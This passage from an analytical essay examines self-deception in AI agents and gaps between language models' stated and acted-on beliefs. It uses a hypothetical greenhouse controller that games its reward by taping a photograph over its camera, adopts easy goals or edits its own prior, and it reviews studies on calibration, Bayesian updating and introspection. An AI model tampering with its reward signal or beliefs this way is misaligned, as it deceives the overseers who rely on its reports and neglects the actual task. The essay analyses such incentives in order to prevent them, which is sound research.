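All of these agents can do this without a false belief. Suppose the greenhouse controller gets a reward of 1 whenever its camera shows healthy seedlings. The seedlings will be healthy with probability 0.8 if it looks after them and 0.1 if it neglects them. Instead of looking after them, it could tape a photograph of healthy seedlings over the lens, which brings a reward of 1 for certain. Care brings an expected reward of 0.8, so the controller uses the photograph. The camera now shows healthy seedlings whether the real ones are alive or dead, so the picture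 is no evidence either way, and the controller's credence that the real ones are healthy stays at 0.1.

The controller has corrupted its reward but still knows the truth about the seedlings. It would deceive itself only if it also failed to account for the photograph. That could happen if it deleted the record of what it had done, like the person who forgets bad news, or if none of its hypotheses included an object in front of the lens. It would then treat the photograph as evidence and become confident that the seedlings were healthy.

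### Judging by present goals and a present model

An agent that can rewrite its own program can also change its goals. The controller could adopt the goal of having dead seedlings, which is easy to achieve. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that whether an agent would do this depends on how it evaluates the future. If it judges future events by the goals it will have at the time, it gains by adopting easy ones. If it judges them by its present goals but ignores how new goals would change its behaviour, it may adopt new goals by accident. If it uses its present goals and also predicts how new ones would change its behaviour, it has no incentive to change them. Such a controller would foresee that adopting the new goal would lead it to let the seedlings die, a bad result by its present goal.

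This result does not deal with the photograph. A controller whose present goal is to receive a high reward signal can keep that goal and still tape over the lens. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that agents can avoid this if their utility is a function of a model of the environment. Such an agent first infers the state of the world from its whole history of actions and observations, then applies its utility function to that state. People do something similar when they care about a pet that is out of sight. Because the controller's history includes the photograph, it values neglect with the photograph at 0.1 and care at 0.8, so it looks after the seedlings.

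The proposal depends on the agent's model being accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this, but argues that an agent with a bad model will have much simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself. This argument is less convincing when the model has only one flaw. A controller with a perfect model of seedlings but no understanding of photographs could run a greenhouse for years before the gap mattered.

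It also matters which model the agent uses to judge its plans. Let U be the value of the world's actual future state, and let M be the estimate of U that the agent's model will give later. The agent could choose the plan with the highest expected U or the one with the highest expected M. If its model will change only by conditioning, and it knows its present credences, the two are the same, because its expected later estimate equals its present one. They can differ if the agent can edit the model. A controller that maximises M can neglect the seedlings and install a prior under which they are certain to be healthy. This is Brunnermeier and Parker's optimism without any concern for results. A controller that maximises U, as estimated by its present model, expects no gain from the edit because it expects the seedlings to be no healthier.

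### Where a machine's motive could come from

An artificial agent has a motive for self-deception if its payoff depends on a belief, or on a proxy for one, and it can change that belief or proxy without learning about the world. Suppose engineers give the controller extra reward for confidence that the seedlings will survive, and a separate program estimates this confidence from the controller's actions, such as how many larger pots it orders for the spring. The controller then has a reason to order pots it does not expect to need. This is self-signalling, with the program interpreting the controller's actions as a person interprets her own statements.

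The engineers can remove that incentive by letting the program read the credence that controls the heating. In the formula for V, p(t | x) then gives probability 1 to the true θ whatever the controller does, so ordering pots no longer changes the estimate. But the controller's payoff still depends on its credence, so it has a motive to edit its prior or delete unwelcome records if it can. Denying it that access would prevent the tampering but leave the motive in place. To remove the motive, the engineers would have to make the payoff depend on the seedlings, as estimated by the controller's present model, instead of on its confidence.

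Even then, the controller's beliefs could serve someone else's motive. Brunnermeier and Parker's investor is optimistic because of the process that gives her a prior, not because she decides to be. Engineers who tune a controller to have low credences in rain play the same role as that process, even if the controller's only goal is healthy seedlings. Changing its goals would not correct those credences, so the engineers have to change what they reward. Rewarding accuracy would work for rain, but it can fail for events that the forecast affects.

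## Stated and acted-on beliefs in language models

The greenhouse controller stores its credence in rain as a number, so its engineers can compare that number with what the roof does. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Nobody programs it to follow Bayes' rule, and it has no stored credence that researchers can look up in the same way. They have to infer its credences from its answers and choices, and they disagree about whether it has any.

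### What counts as a belief

*A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts a talk on medical decisions made by language models. A listener objected to the word "beliefs", and the speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent.

Interpretationist philosophers hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Ward and colleagues' notion of acceptance is a yes-or-no version of this idea. *From Imitation to Introspection* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses this notion to evaluate ten language models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) extends the interpretationist idea to degrees of belief.

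The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was the hidden enemy, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, the researchers used three prompts to ask how likely the event was and thirteen to ask for a decision, such as whether to order a test. They presented the same decision in several ways. For example, a bet that wins 9 points or loses 1 calls for the same choice as an instruction to act whenever the probability is above 10 percent.

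Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. For each decision,

ln(P(act) / (1 − P(act))) = α + β × ln(z / (1 − z)), with β above zero

The values of α and β can differ between prompts, but the probability of acting must rise with z. Without a restriction like this, a single number could encode any behaviour. The formula also gives the value of z at which the model is as likely to act as not. If α is 2.8 and β is 2, that value is 0.2.

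The researchers estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the most capable models, predictions from a single stated probability improved on chance by over 90 percent as much as predictions from all the other answers together.

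These results do not establish that z is a belief, because two unconnected calculations would also agree if both were good at recognising sick patients. To rule this out, an experimenter has to hold the case fixed and see whether statements and choices still vary together. Smolin and Wilder did something close to this with two models, sampling several passages of reasoning about the same case and asking for probabilities and decisions after each. About half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from differences between the passages. Decisions and probabilities generally predicted each other better when they followed the same passage.

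A belief can therefore belong partly to one conversation rather than to the model as a whole, so researchers have to decide whether they are testing beliefs within a conversation or beliefs the model holds across conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) elicits the probabilities of related events both in separate conversations and within a single one, and treats coherence within a single conversation as the weaker requirement.

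### Whether the updates are Bayesian

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models often broke the probability axioms, and in much the same ways as people. Even so, many researchers have described models' learning from examples in a prompt as approximate Bayesian inference.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes tested whether language models learn in context as a Bayesian would, using the rule that expected future credence equals present credence. They showed six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the results of 50 tosses of a simulated coin and had them continue the series. The tosses a model generates contain no new information about the coin, so they cannot change a Bayesian model's forecast on average. Falck and colleagues call such a change an "introspective hallucination".

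When the models added 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they added 100, departures were more frequent. Small errors could explain the difference, because a model with a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each toss has a 22 percent chance of doing so within 25 tosses and a 63 percent chance within 100. This explanation is less convincing for the other experiments, which used fairly short continuations. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a simple medical task written in words. Testing a model through samples also makes it hard to tell whether its predictions have changed or the samples have varied by chance. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids this problem by reading the model's probabilities for the next words directly.

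He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the same rule to reasoning in ordinary language. They measured the credence b that a model expressed before and after each step of reasoning, and fitted a line through the changes:

change in b = M × b + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. It should be zero for a Bayesian, because a Bayesian's present credence does not predict the direction of its next change. If M is positive, high credences tend to rise relative to low ones. Suppose M is 0.1 and a credence of 0.5 stays at 0.5. A model that starts at 0.6 will then be at 0.61 after one step and, if the pattern continues, at about 0.76 after ten. A model that starts at 0.4 will fall to about 0.24 after ten steps.

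He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, disputed opinions from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether to accept research papers. When a model reasoned alone, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and instructions. It averaged 0.10 for the disputed opinions, 0.04 for the forecasts and about 0.06 for the papers. The researchers report 0.086 for the papers, but that is the average with three negative scores counted as positive. All three came from models told to stick to their initial view. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

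A positive score can also arise when a model corrects overly cautious first answers, rather than entrenching its opinion. For example, if events it puts at 0.6 happen 80 percent of the time, good reasoning will push its high credences up and its low ones down. That should make its forecasts better, but He and colleagues found that forecasts were worse in the combinations with scores further from zero. They did not establish the same link for the papers.

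A more serious doubt concerns the measure of credence. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read each step and judged how confident it sounded. Random errors in these judgements could not explain the result, because if the judge overestimates an opening credence, that credence will seem to fall afterwards, which lowers the score. But people often write more firmly at the end of an argument than at the beginning. If models have learned this habit, the score may partly measure style. Offering the model the same bet before and after it reasons would show whether the credence it acts on had changed too.

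More recent evidence suggests that models can update roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but not reliably over long periods. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers had models infer an opponent's type from its moves. They compared the models' updates with correct ones using the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, a correlation introduced in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). Updates were approximately Bayesian at first but became less so as the games went on, both in the models' stated beliefs and in the credences researchers read from their internal activity. A high correlation does not rule out large errors, because a model that always updated half as far as it should would still get a perfect score.

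### Betting against a stated probability

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model the market's probability and asked it to place a bet. A model with a credence of 0.9 in an event should bet on it if the market's probability is 0.75, because by its own estimate each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average.

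At most 79 percent of any model's bets were on the side its own probability favoured, and most of the GPT models' bets were on the wrong side. Poor betting skill alone doesn't explain this, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed exactly the right bet every time when the event was a fair coin toss.

Even if the models took the market's probability as evidence, a model that moves from 0.9 part of the way towards 0.75 should still bet on the event, only less. The bets were not random either, since their directions had a correlation of about 90 percent between two versions of the task with different goals. The bets and the probabilities may instead have come from different calculations, or the method of asking may not have captured the credence the model used.

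Two further experiments found weaker mismatches. In one, models answering trivia questions could use a search tool they knew to be reliable. Most searched somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some combinations of model and method the relationship was close to zero. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were best at defending the answers they were confident of and giving up the rest, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller ones. Across all the experiments, a model's calibration was a poor predictor of how consistently it acted.

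These results and Smolin and Wilder's can both hold, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose a model acts on a probability of 0.6 when it states 0.9, on 0.5 when it states 0.8, and so on. Its statements and choices would rank all cases in the same order, so Smolin and Wilder could predict one from the other. But if the market put an event's probability at 0.75, the model would bet against the event despite stating 0.9. The studies also tested different models. Smolin and Wilder's strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, is newer than any that Pal and colleagues tested, and it came closest to acting at the thresholds in its instructions.

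A model's stated confidence can also differ from the confidence it acts on when it has to decide whether to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and silence earns nothing. A model that is 70 percent confident should stay silent, since answering would lose 2 points on average. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models mostly kept answering when penalties were high. A simple rule that applied the models' stated confidence would have avoided large losses.

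Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer a question and state their confidence, then choose whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. On Ramsey's view, such a report could correctly describe the credence the model acts on, even when that credence is a poor guide to the truth.

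### What the gap could mean

A mismatch between what a model states and what it chooses does not by itself show a divergence in the sense used here, because the statement may not be about the model's own beliefs. If a model is asked how likely rain is, its answer is about the weather. It would show a false self-ascribed credence if it said that it would close the roof at a price of 50 euros and then left it open at that price. Most of these experiments include only questions about the world, and at least four other explanations could account for their results.

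The wording of the prompt may have changed the answer. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher z to act when a prompt described the action as a bet, although the effect was largely absent in the strongest model. Pal and colleagues found that asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage with its answer made it defend its answers more consistently. The improvement was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 when they measured confidence by repeated sampling, but only 0.01 when they read it from the probabilities of single words.

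Training may also reward particular statements or actions. A model whose training rewarded answering more than abstaining may answer regardless of how confident it says it is. In an example involving moral judgements, *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that models took account of the share of men and women in a profession when they estimated whether someone belonged to it. But they condemned a person who judged that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had done the same. This resembles the hiring committee member who denies a generalisation but acts on it. The models' behaviour would show a wrong self-model only if they also denied making such judgements.

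A model may have different preferences from those in its instructions. Suppose it puts a patient's risk of disease at 30 percent and has been told that missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. It should order a test, since those costs justify testing whenever the risk is above 10 percent. If it doesn't, it may be acting on a lower credence, or it may be weighing false alarms more heavily than it was told to. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to fall back on their own preferences. The paper therefore specifies the costs and uses tasks with a known correct credence to check the belief and the decision separately.

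Finally, the statement and the choice may come from separate computations. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops a test for gaps between the two that preferences alone cannot explain. If the stated probability contains everything the model has worked out about a patient, the model's decision should reveal nothing more about whether the patient is ill. But if the model regularly states the same risk for two patients, say 0.3, and orders a diagnostic test only for the one who turns out to be ill, its decisions use information that its statements leave out. Smolin and Wilder applied a similar test to their z and found that, for capable models, little such information remained.

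The following table lists results that would help to tell these explanations apart. More than one could be true of the same model.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to wording | The gap shrinks or reverses when the prompt changes but its meaning does not |
| Trained answers | The gap grows when researchers train the model further to give certain answers, and is small on neutral topics |
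| Different preferences | A single change to the assumed costs makes all the choices fit the stated probabilities |
| Separate computations | Altering the internal signal behind the statement leaves the choice unchanged |
| Wrong self-model | The model mispredicts its own choices under the same wording, and correcting its description of itself improves the predictions but not the choices |

### Predicting oneself

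Asking a model to predict its own behaviour tests its self-model more directly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* tested whether models could predict their success on a task. All the models were overconfident, though most predicted their success better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling which tasks they would pass, except among the Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

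Better-than-chance predictions do not require self-knowledge, because a model could base them only on how hard the tasks are for everyone. To test for this, a second model could be given the same tasks and the first model's past results. If it predicted the first model's successes equally well, the experiment would not show that the first model had special access to itself. Overconfidence is easier to interpret, since a model that predicts more successes than it achieves is wrong about itself, however it reached its predictions.

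A model can also be wrong about whether it has made a choice. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a game of twenty questions, in which the model has to pick a target secretly and answer yes or no until the user guesses it. A human player remembers an object, but a model could give plausible answers without having picked one, and would then be wrong to say it had something in mind. Checking its answers for consistency would not be enough to detect this, because they might never contradict each other. An experimenter could restart the game many times from the same point and ask for the target each time. If the target kept changing, this would suggest that the model had not picked one.

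Researchers also need to ask for a self-report more than once. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that leading models rarely contradicted themselves when researchers repeated questions that left no room for ambiguity or indifference. Models that other researchers had trained on narrow tasks to study particular faults often contradicted themselves, including about their own introspection. A single answer from such a model may be weak evidence of what it would answer next time.

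### Detecting an inserted concept

Researchers can test whether a model's self-reports depend on its internal state by changing that state and checking whether the reports change. In concept injection, they find a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept and add it while the model is running. They then ask the model whether it detects an inserted "thought" and what the thought is about.

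*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from such experiments that modern models have at least a "limited, functional form of introspective awareness". It adds that models often make up claims about their mental states, and that it is unclear how the results carry over to more natural conditions.

A correct answer could have a simpler cause. The inserted pattern might make the model more likely to say yes to any question, or make it write about the concept and then infer from its own words that something is wrong. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out conditions that exclude such cases. The report must be accurate and change when the internal state changes. The state must influence the report directly, not through text the model has already written. The model must also represent that it is in the state, and not just put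 the state into words. A model that says "ocean" because researchers inserted the concept of an ocean may satisfy the other conditions but not this one. The researchers kept the visible text the same while changing the internal activity, and varied where they inserted the pattern. They interpret their findings as evidence that the model processes information about its internal state before it answers.

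A model may detect much more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a hidden signal of concepts injected earlier and recovered up to 1.66 bits of information about which concept it was, roughly enough to narrow ten equally likely concepts down to three. Across prompts, the amount of information correlated with the model's sensitivity to injections (0.68), which is evidence against the model only reacting to a general disturbance. By contrast, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) states in its title that introspection does not depend on the concept's content. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could make the right concept slightly more probable without being able to name it.

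Noticing a foreign concept is also different from knowing one's credence. A person may notice ringing in her ears and still be wrong about how confident she is that it will rain. A more direct test would change the internal activity that represents how likely rain is, then ask the model how likely it thinks rain is, what it would pay to close the roof, and whether to close it. If the decision changed but both reports stayed the same, the model would have the same fault as the greenhouse controller. If all three answers changed together, the model's reports would depend on the same state as its choices, at least for that question.
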